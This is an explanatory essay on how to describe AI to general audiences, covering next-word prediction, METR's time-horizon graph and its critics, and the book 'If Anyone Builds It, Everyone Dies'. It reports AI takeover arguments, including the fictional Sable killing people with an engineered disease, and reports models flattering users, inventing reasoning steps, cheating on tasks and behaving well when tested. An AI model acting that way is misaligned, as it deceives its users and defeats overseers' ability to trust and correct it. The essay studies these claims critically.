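Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, copied a model's activity at the line break from one poem into another with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the lines then took the other poem's rhyme. In every other model they tried, including one with 70 billion adjustable numbers, the swap had almost no effect. In the largest of these models, they could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but the model did not use it there. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar swap in much smaller models, and the rhyme moved in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. Jacopin regards this as a limit on how widely Anthropic's finding applies, not a refutation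 of it.

Some models choose a rhyme in advance and write towards it, while others rhyme without planning ahead. A listener can't conclude from the phrase "next word" that planning is impossible, or from the carrot poem that every chatbot plans.

### The argument over "only"

In a June 2025 essay in *The Atlantic*, *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, Tyler Austin Harper argued that language models write without thinking, by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Harper worried that people who do not know this will believe a chatbot understands them or feels something for them, and that companies will profit from the mistake.

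In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that puts words together by probability, with no reference to what they mean. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the danger of reading meaning into such output back to ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966. If a user typed "You hate me", a simple rule swapped the pronouns and produced "What makes you think I hate you?" The program gave a convincing impression of conversation because its users supplied the meaning themselves. Bender thinks people who test current models make a similar mistake when they interpret a series of likely next words as reasoning.

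There is evidence for the risk Harper and Bender have in mind. Cheng and colleagues found that comparisons of AI to friends and teachers became more common between 2023 and 2024. In an interview about the parrot metaphor, Bender, Costello and colleagues discuss how careless human-like language can also hide the harms these systems do. A person who remembers that a program is choosing likely words may be slower to confide in it.

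Piper objects that the phrase misleads people about everything other than how a model picks its words. Piper borrows the term "highbrow misinformation" from the philosopher Joseph Heath, who used it for claims that are rarely false as worded but leave educated readers with a false belief. Harper had been promoting the essay as a reply to people who expect AI to change employment soon, but readers can infer very little about employment from how a model picks its words. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that the description is out of date because it fits models from before developers relied on reinforcement learning.

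One reader of Piper's article replied that Harper was right. The reader argued that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that nearly all the information in a model comes from pre-training. The reader is right about the output. Barak made the same point about pre-training with the forklift, but a small amount of later training can still decide how a model behaves.

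Bender's own position is narrower than the slogan. *Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, 2026) explains that the 2021 paper was about the risks of ever larger language models, at a time when few people used them to generate text. Bender also objects to critics who add the word "just", because "just a stochastic parrot" places a model low on some scale that the 2021 paper never mentioned. A LessWrong commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* likewise read the 2021 paper as a claim about models that have had only pre-training. On that reading, Piper and Bender disagree less about the 2021 paper than about whether its description still fits.

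A lecture by Bender (2026) restates an argument from 2020 that an intelligent octopus with access only to the form of human messages would learn only patterns of form. In the original version, the octopus listens in on an underwater cable between two people and learns to imitate their replies. But when a bear attacks one of them and that person asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus has no useful advice to give. That prediction was testable, and it has held up poorly, since chatbots now give usable advice about practical problems that no text describes exactly. Reinforcement learning also gives models information the octopus lacked. For example, a model scored on whether its program ran learns from what the text did as well as from its form.

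The explanation from ELIZA has a similar limit. It works only when a human reader supplies the meaning, as ELIZA's users did. A reader's impression cannot explain why a proof is correct when a computer has checked every step, or why a piece of software works when it is run. Whether a model understands the proof or feels anything remains an open question, and Harper and Bender may be right about it.

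Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who say AI only predicts the next word confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human beings to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input, but nobody concludes from this that people only predict sensations.

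Alexander's best example is a task that really is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line will break in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and it rotates the curve to compare that number with the line length. Nobody could have guessed this from the words "predicts the next token", which reveal little about a model's inner workings. The example does not show that those workings resemble human thought, and Alexander accepts that the two will differ, perhaps in important ways.

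### Errors, plans and new abilities

The phrase is most useful for predicting errors. People who have heard that the model produces likely text will suspect that it could invent a reference, and will be right to check, while those who imagine a database or a library will trust it. Anthropic makes the same connection, noting that a model that must always guess during training has an incentive to make things up.

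Models do not always make something up when they lack the facts, though the phrase "only predicts the next word" leads people to expect this. Anthropic found that Claude's default was to decline to answer, and that a feature for familiar names could switch this default off. Claude declined when asked about an unknown person called Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially turned on the features for a known answer, it replied that Batkin plays chess. The same failure can occur naturally when a model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. This is a reason to be most suspicious of answers about people and things that are only somewhat well known.

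Flattery is harder to foresee from the phrase "AI only predicts the next word". When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with a wrong hint, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led to it. jsr6720's *AI and the man behind the curtain*, which quotes Harper with approval, also warns readers that the machine is trained to reinforce what they already feel. The warning is a good one, but it comes from knowing about the scores used in training. A listener who had heard only about word-guessing would have no reason to expect this behavior.

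Some of AI's unevenness seems to come from prediction. Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that it arguably results from training networks to mimic human language. A reader of Boris the Brave's post defended the phrase on similar grounds, saying that models do best where good training text is plentiful. A listener can reasonably trust a model more with common tasks than with rare ones, but this rule is weaker in mathematics and programming, where developers can score millions of new attempts.

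The phrase badly misleads people about planning. Someone who thinks of a phone's autocomplete will not expect a chatbot to finish a long job. While writing the article, Piper asked Claude to find and install a pre-trained model, which it did within five minutes. In another window, Claude was modifying a video game. Told only that the game had crashed and that there was a screenshot on the desktop, it found the screenshot, read the error message and fixed the fault. An agent can do this kind of work without a hidden plan, because it can write its plan out as text. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* steps back from the parrot image for agents in particular.

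Piper's own rule is to expect Claude to do what a very smart, very motivated person would do. It works better for long tasks on a computer, but another reader called it hyperbolic and asked whether Piper would give Claude a credit card and let it book a trip. The rule also encourages the mistake that Vafa and colleagues studied, which is to assume that a system that can do hard problems can also do easy ones, as a very smart person nearly always can.

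The mathematical results of 2026 have shown that AI can produce new ideas. People who take "only" seriously also tend to expect that it can just rearrange existing ones, but the phrase never justified that expectation, because a model produces a new proof one token at a time, just as it produces a cliché. The results don't mean that models will soon be able to do everything. One of Piper's readers, who was equally tired of the parrot image, complained that some people treat its failure as proof that superintelligence is five or ten years away.

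Piper suggests describing chatbots as machines that interpret a text and find the response their creators would most approve of. This explains chatbots' flattery better than next-word prediction does, but it leaves out the automatic checks behind much of the progress in mathematics and programming. A speaker could instead say, "It writes one word at a time. It learned first by imitating text and then by trying things and getting scores." This takes a few seconds longer to say and gives the listener a reason to ask what earned a high score.

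## Measuring AI in hours of human work

Someone who knows that a chatbot writes one word at a time still can't tell how big a job it could finish. A crane's lifting power can be measured in tonnes, but intelligence has no agreed unit. In March 2025, the nonprofit METR proposed a familiar one, the hour of human work. Its graph plots the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete against the models' release dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) quotes a description of the graph as "the most important chart in the world".

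### Timing people, then testing models

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. They measured how long tasks take by timing people with relevant skills. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these are mostly professionals in programming, machine learning or computer security, with about five years' experience on average. The tasks come from the same fields and have results that software can check.

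When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates how long the task would take a person. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR's staff look for runs in which the model cheated.

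A model usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. The formula that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling choices is equivalent to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off. When $t$ equals $h$ the fraction is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, the number on the graph. The length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

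Suppose that a model has a horizon of ten hours, and that it reaches 80 percent success on tasks a fifth as long. Then $\beta = \ln 4 / \ln 5 \approx 0.86$, and the curve predicts the following:

| Time a person needs | Model's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 50 hours | 20% |

A speaker might say this model can do ten-hour tasks, but it succeeds four times in five only on two-hour ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) drew attention to this gap soon after the graph appeared. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. METR put its 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon at a little over one hour.

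### What a ten-hour horizon does not promise

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, in hours of human work. Many people who hear "ten hours" will instead picture an AI working alone for that long. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, so a model might finish a ten-hour task in two hours, or fail at it in less. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like fixing a complicated program in which each fix exposes another fault.

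The figure applies to METR's own mix of tasks, but people may also naturally assume that the model can do any job of that length. In clarifications published by METR (2026) in January, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that horizons are fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

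Office work differs from METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and need no knowledge of a particular workplace. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would need less time. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check.

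These differences help explain why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks, a question raised by Epoch AI. The writer Benjamin Todd gives the example of putting up a shelf, which involves deciding where it goes, choosing a design that suits the room, hiring a contractor, agreeing on a price and checking the result. Each step is short, but none comes with complete instructions and an automatic check.

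A 50 percent success rate is enough for some jobs but not others. Someone who can spot failures at a glance may find a system that works half the time useful. But METR's author points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to notice. In the worked example, the curve reaches 98 percent for tasks that take a person about six and a half minutes. That figure is uncertain because METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability.

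A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task from the group that always fails will therefore not help the user.

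Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, told MIT Technology Review that "people are reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson quotes her at the start of a piece on the chart's major misunderstandings. When METR updated its time horizon graph in November 2026, MIT Technology Review wrote that people had often misinterpreted the original because its measures were complicated, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

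Coverage of the update was a little careless. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) presents a 50 percent horizon on certain kinds of task as a claim about work in general. A manager who took that headline literally would expect to hand over an employee's whole week of work to AI. Faisal and Newsroom America both write that the original graph showed task length doubling every four months. But Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and said the pace may have picked up since 2024.

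### A working week, with wide margins

Kwa and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's o3, from spring 2025, could complete tasks that take a person around 110 minutes. Faisal reports from The Information that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's ranges for earlier models suggest that a figure like "a working week" should be read loosely. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's author had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

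The intervals became so wide because models were becoming able to do most of the tasks in the test, which left little evidence about where their success rate drops to half. In early 2026 METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and people had completed few of the longest under timed conditions. In May 2026 METR put a notice on the graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

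In one of METR's own checks, staff changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. Oddly, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on very easy tasks make it slope more gently and cross 50 percent at a longer task length. Without those failures, it can drop more steeply. In another check, METR left out the publicly available tasks, and the same model's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to just over seven.

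Critics also object to METR's data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the programming tasks contrived and the group of people METR timed very small and biased. This matters a good deal for any one model's horizon. If the people METR timed took twice as long as typical engineers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. But horizons would still take the same time to double, because the error would multiply every point on the graph by two.

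ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to see how much such problems matter. An error as large as the typical difference between the people METR timed would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. It is therefore more trustworthy than the horizons, although it would also be wrong if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones. METR's author says a colleague worries about this because the lengths of most of the long tasks are estimates.

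Equal steps on METR's graph may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human time with difficulty for AI on 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on the graph's logarithmic scale.

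### OpenAI's count of its own research tasks

METR chooses its tasks for a test, but an AI company can also measure how its agents do on work that somebody needs done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported this for tasks that the company's own researchers delegated to agents. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

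The agents' completion rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, or watching a model's training for signs that something has gone wrong. For writing the software that runs a finished model for its users, it was 25 percent. A researcher who knew only the overall rate would expect about an even chance of success with either kind of work, and would check the monitoring too much or the code too little. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) led with the overall rate, while *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) led with the contrast between the two kinds of work.

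An overall rate can also change when the agents do not. Suppose that researchers delegated only these two kinds of task. A mix of 39 percent monitoring and 61 percent coding would give

$$0.39 \times 79 + 0.61 \times 25 \approx 46 \text{ percent}.$$

If researchers noticed what the agents were good at and delegated equal amounts of each kind of work, the rate would rise to 52 percent even if the agents did not improve. Real researchers delegate many kinds of work, and the doubling since March is too large to explain entirely this way, but some of it could come from people learning what to delegate.

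OpenAI's agents thus succeeded about half the time on real tasks of two to four hours, whereas GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such differences that METR's graph and the forecasts that extend it badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam compares horizons at 80 percent success. Extending METR's trend to 1 September 2026 gives 26.7 hours for the best models, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure must be about 12 minutes. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratio falls to 33. The equivalent ratio for Google's internal data is 41.

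These ratios are imprecise. Naam had to infer the METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and horizons at 80 percent are very sensitive to failures that have little to do with task length. For example, if a fifth of the tasks were impossible as described, no agent could get above 80 percent at any length. Naam discusses this objection and still thinks the gap is large. Even if the true ratio is five rather than 33, a listener who applies METR's hours to an ordinary workplace will expect far too much of AI.

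In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so it is not surprising that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. This is another example of jagged performance, which a single number of hours cannot convey.

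### Whether the numbers helped anyone forecast

Measuring AI in hours might still be useful if it helps people anticipate progress. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the horizon for the end of the year. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by then. Cotra suspected that the pace had risen and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

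METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came within weeks. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12 hours literally. A working week is about 40 hours, so by November the best model had reached the top of the range that Cotra had thought likely. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough. Still, the forecast was specific enough for Cotra to see within two months that it was probably too low, which would not have been possible with a prediction that AI would "keep improving quickly".

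Cotra worked directly from METR's trend and still guessed too low. Forecasts that look further ahead depend even more on assumptions. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, provided that their results carry over to real software work. But METR's author points out that its tasks are all self-contained, while most work that takes months involves other people. The author also mentions a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which changing one setting, how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, can move the arrival of the first AI that automates coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

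Cotra admits to having expected too little and Naam thinks forecasters expected too much, but they are largely checking different predictions. Cotra forecast results on METR's own test, where horizons grew faster than the long-run trend implied. Naam asks how long a task agents can reliably complete inside a company, where progress from June to October was much slower than the trend implied. In January 2026, a lay reader who trusted METR's trend would have expected a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. That was about half what METR measured in its own tests in November, and several times too high for the research tasks at OpenAI.

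## A popular book and short pitches on superintelligence

METR's graph covers systems that already exist, so anyone who wants to know about later ones has to extend the trend line. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to describe those later systems directly for readers without technical training. They first argue that superintelligence would be dangerous, then tell a story in which a fictional AI called Sable kills everyone. They end with remedies, including international monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than eight of the best chips from 2024.

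Soares gave a short version of the argument to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* He argued that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so the systems end up with drives that nobody chose. If developers make these systems much smarter, he said, the systems will rearrange the world for their own purposes, and people will die as a side effect. A listener could repeat this argument after hearing it once, since it contains no technical terms, but still couldn't say what the system would actually do.

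### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares address this difficulty on the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Someone playing chess against the program Stockfish 17 can't predict its moves, because that would require playing at least as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it will win. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares think that as an AI system acting in the real world gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goal.

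Elo ratings put numbers on this. If one player's rating is $d$ points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 400 points gives $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, and a gap of 800 points gives $1/1.01 \approx 0.99$. Over 100 games, a score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The best program of 2020 stood 676 points above the strongest person on record, which gives the program about 0.98. That figure is rough, because programs earn their ratings mainly by playing one another. The formula contains no information about moves, only about past results.

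A spectator can be surer of the result of a chess game than of any move that leads to it. The website's explanation is that the rules of chess fix every consequence of every move, and although nobody can work them all out, a stronger player knows more of them. So if Stockfish makes a move that looks like a blunder, the spectator should normally conclude that they have missed something.

The comparison supports the conditional claim that if a system is much better than people at getting its way in the world, it will probably get its way. It gives no reason to think anyone will build one. It also depends on features of chess that the world may not share. Both players start with the same pieces, and a decent club player should beat Stockfish if Stockfish starts without its queen. Against a superintelligence, people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power switches. Chess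 is also complicated enough to reward extra skill, unlike noughts and crosses, where a careful child can draw against any opponent. And everyone knows that Stockfish's goal is checkmate, while Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument about what goals a superintelligence would have.

An AI system can beat people without being better than them at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on LessWrong, discusses "fortresses", defensive chess positions that the engine Stockfish can misjudge although people understand them. Stockfish still dominates human players. A silly mistake by an AI system therefore doesn't show that it would lose a contest with people.

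### "But how?"

A listener who asks how a superintelligence would kill everyone learns from the chess argument only that it would find a way. That is unsatisfying, and the question is reasonable because the answer helps show whether the world is more like chess or noughts and crosses. If someone can describe several plausible routes, it is probably more like chess, and the human head start may not be enough. Failure to describe any would be some evidence for the opposite view.

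Yudkowsky and Soares do try to explain how an AI could threaten anyone while it is "stuck inside a computer", one of the chapter's questions listed in *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's website. Their best guess is that it would use technology that people did not know was possible, and they compare this to the Aztecs facing guns. Transformer's *Book Review* praises the passage for explaining why nobody can predict the method. But smallpox and large numbers of local allies did much to defeat the Aztecs, so a listener who knows that history might instead expect an AI to win with the help of people.

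One LessWrong user found the usual answers too abstract and asked for an account of superintelligence that would be as frightening as standing in a lion's enclosure, but that didn't rely on a long book or science fiction. The example of Stockfish, a chess program, did not help because the user had to generalise from one game to every human activity. The user thought people could at least name things a greater intelligence would improve, such as aircraft and software. One of the fastest aircraft flies at about 3.3 kilometres a second, far below light's speed of about 300,000 kilometres a second, and much software has undiscovered flaws.

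The example of software flaws is more useful because it describes something an AI system could do from inside a computer. The speed of light is only an upper limit, which is no reason to think an aircraft could get near it. Fear is also a poor test of an explanation, because people can be terrified of a danger without knowing whether it can reach them.

The story of Sable gives one complete answer to "how?", but a detailed story is always less likely than the general claim it illustrates. Suppose that a story has ten steps, and that each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before. The chance of the whole story is then

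$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11.$$

A critic can therefore reject the story without having a good argument against the general claim, and a reader who finds the story gripping may believe it too readily. In the story, Sable kills people with a laboratory-made disease. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the disease a "mega-cancer", and the reviewer regards this part of the book as science fiction.

*Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how AI in Context's 40-minute video of the story removed parts of the plot and made Sable more like current AI. In the book, for example, Sable can reason in raw numbers instead of words, which the most powerful models of the time did not do. Bringing Sable closer to current AI probably makes the story easier to believe, but also takes it further from the book authors' forecast, in which nobody expects the decisive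 technology.

### What reviewers made of the parables

Nearly every chapter of the book opens with a parable or is itself fiction. Transformer's reviewer thought the parables often worked but found the prose painful. Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, found the book easy to read but AI doom less visceral than nuclear war. The reviewer in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* had wanted a simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's case, which was otherwise scattered through more than a million words of online writing, and mostly got one. The reviewer in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and was disappointed.

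*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a post on the blog of the AI company Mechanize, criticizes the book for offering parables where readers would expect evidence. Mechanize has an interest in the matter, but the criticism has some merit. Because the author decides how a parable ends, the parable can make an argument easier to follow but can't serve as evidence for it. The imaginary dialogue about the Chicago reactor has the same weakness.

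The most serious criticism is that the book relies on fast takeoff, a sharp rise in AI ability from below human level to far above it, but gives the idea only two sentences in the introduction. *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025) argues that fast takeoff is necessary both for the story of Sable and for the claim that people will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. If AI improves gradually, developers can study systems that are nearly as capable and learn from their failures. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but Collier was not convinced. Without an explanation of fast takeoff, a lay reader cannot tell whether to expect years of visible warnings or none, which is among the most practical things an account of future AI could provide.

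Collier also doubts that the book's argument depends on "grown, not crafted" as much as it seems to. In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that people would write AI's code by hand, but he already expected it to have alien values because he thought its values would change suddenly as it improved itself. If that is still his main reason, how developers train today's systems matters less to the argument than readers of the book will think. The training may even be a reason for hope, since current models learn from human writing and pick up human ways of thinking.

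Some people who are less certain than the authors recommend the book anyway. Collier names the widely read bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of its better-connected rivals, and being told "moral clarity". Most people in AI safety, including Alexander, are uncertain and confused, and a clear message helps to get attention. But a reader who trusts the title will come away much surer than most people who study the risk. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* insists that all that matters is whether the claim is correct.

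### Ants and dinosaurs

Soon after the book appeared, Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that people who build a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. The comparison corrects the common mistake of thinking that AI can be dangerous only if it hates people. It is less clear about how much harm to expect. Builders have destroyed many ant heaps and there are still plenty of ants, so a listener could reasonably predict that a superintelligence would kill a lot of people but leave others alive.

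Transformer's reviewer raises a similar objection, asking why humans keep monkeys around. One reader replied that more than half of primate species are endangered, largely because people want their forests for timber and farmland. That is a good answer to anyone who finds the survival of monkeys comforting, but it doesn't establish that "everyone dies". To support that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares have to add something the ant analogy does not convey, that a superintelligence would keep taking land, energy and materials until people could no longer live.

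The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, objects instead that Yudkowsky explained at length why superintelligence would be bad, but never why anyone would succeed in building it. Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would ask why the speaker expects anyone to clone one. In Newport's view, after ChatGPT made anything seem possible, people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived began asking what would happen *when* it did.

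In the comments, an AI safety researcher agreed with Newport that language models would not lead to superintelligence, but thought that some other method might within 20 years. The researcher argued that human brains work by some procedure, and that a computer could run the same procedure faster and on a larger scale. The researcher also thought a talk about fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and many of them expected to succeed, and added that people move a heater away from the curtains without proof that it will start a fire. Another reader pointed out that experts had been wrong before, for example about how soon self-driving cars would be common.

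Newport wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, and that nobody knew how to make AI capable of building advanced AI. METR's findings about a year later, on week-long software tasks and on faster progress at Anthropic, suggest otherwise. This does not prove that superintelligence is coming, but the dinosaur now looks like a poor comparison. Newport is still right that the explanation is inadequate, because a listener who hears only about ants gets no reason to expect the skyscraper. MIRI's essay *The Problem* gives such reasons, and a speaker with a few minutes could use one.

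### Three terms and their replacements

Many people who speak for AI safety have less than a few minutes to make their case, and the usual advice is to drop the technical terms. One writer on LessWrong, following the engineers' rule "keep it simple, stupid", makes the case in four sentences: companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than people; nobody understands how the machines work; they have been caught lying, cheating and manipulating; and if that doesn't change, people will lose control of their future or die. The writer welcomes comparisons with *The Terminator*, because audiences already know the film and a speaker can correct the details.

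The pitch is easy to follow, and its last sentence keeps an important "if". The film is a riskier choice because its machines are openly hostile. Someone who has it in mind will watch for hostility and relax if a system is friendly, but Yudkowsky and Soares warn that friendliness during training is weak evidence of what a smarter system would do. A speaker would have to correct the expectation that a dangerous system will seem hostile, as well as the image of robot skeletons.

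The Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety* likewise recommends everyday language. The table gives short phrases that people can use for three technical terms. The second phrase is Soares's and the third comes from the Center for AI Safety.

| Term | What it means | Everyday replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Very different goals make some of the same steps useful, such as getting money or avoiding being switched off | "It will want power" |
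| Inner misalignment | Training rewards one thing, but the system learns to pursue another | "You don't get what you train for" |
| Alignment | Getting a system to pursue the aims that people intend | "Keeping it under control" |

**Instrumental convergence.** A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to make money could both use more computers, and neither can finish if someone switches it off. Both therefore have a reason to seek power, even if they have no love of it. "It will want power" leaves out this reason, and a listener may sensibly object that a computer has no ambition. The phrase also makes all systems sound equally dangerous, although the full argument gives more reason to expect trouble from capable systems with long, open-ended tasks. A system with a short, limited task, such as adding up a column of figures, has little use for money or more computers.

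**Inner misalignment.** Soares's phrase is good, but it covers two different failures. Developers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing and get a system that pursues something else. A better reward can fix the first failure without fixing the second. Soares told Greenberg that the line between them is blurry in practice. If a chatbot trained on users' approval flatters people, it may have learned exactly what was rewarded, or it may have learned flattery because that was easier than being helpful.

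The phrase also leaves out the argument about evidence. Early humans liked sweet and fatty food, and in their surroundings this led them to eat well. The same taste later led to biscuits and fast food. Someone who watched early humans could not have told whether they cared about health or about sweetness, because they would have behaved the same way in either case. Soares thinks a helpful chatbot presents the same puzzle, and that the rare cases where it behaves badly are more informative.

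Suppose a system that really wants to help behaves well in 99 percent of conversations, and one that only wants approval does so in 97 percent. A good conversation then multiplies the odds that the system wants to help by only $0.99/0.97 \approx 1.02$, while a bad one multiplies the odds that it only wants approval by $0.03/0.01 = 3$. Soares is therefore right that bad cases count for more. But about 54 good conversations cancel out one bad one, so if bad cases become rarer, that should count in favour of the more hopeful theory. Greenberg pressed him on this point, noting that GPT-5 was much better behaved than GPT-3. The best reply is that a system that knows it is being tested may behave well on either theory, in which case even thousands of good results prove little.

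**Alignment.** A bank can install cameras to stop a dishonest employee from stealing, or it can hire an honest one. Only the cameras are a form of control. The difference matters for superintelligence because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much smarter system to get past any control. Someone who hears that the problem is control will naturally suggest an off switch. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 8.8 percent mentioned human control as a reason to reject a one-sentence warning about extinction. Describing the problem as control also leaves out whose control it is, since a system that helps a criminal build a weapon is under someone's control.

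The case for dropping all three terms is still strong. A listener who has never heard of instrumental convergence can predict nothing from the name, so they lose nothing by hearing the everyday phrase instead. Terms can also mislead the people who use them. *Thought-Terminating Jargon* describes how its author used to cite "miscalculation" as a reason why nuclear deterrence might fail, then realised they had been using the word without an actual idea in mind.

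A longer sentence in plain words can restore most of what the replacements lose. Instead of "it will want power", a speaker could say, "Give it almost any big, long job, and it would help to have more money and computers and not to be switched off." That sentence keeps the main conditions without using jargon.

A short account can also give a wrong explanation instead of leaving one out. In *AI 101*, Jim VandeHei (2026) explains AI in everyday words for Axios readers. He gives the example of an agent that books a trip, where a chatbot would only describe how to book it, and a reader can predict a good deal from this. But he attributes the mystery of how models work partly to their random choice of output, and turning the randomness off doesn't make a model any easier to understand.

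### What jargon and easy texts do to readers

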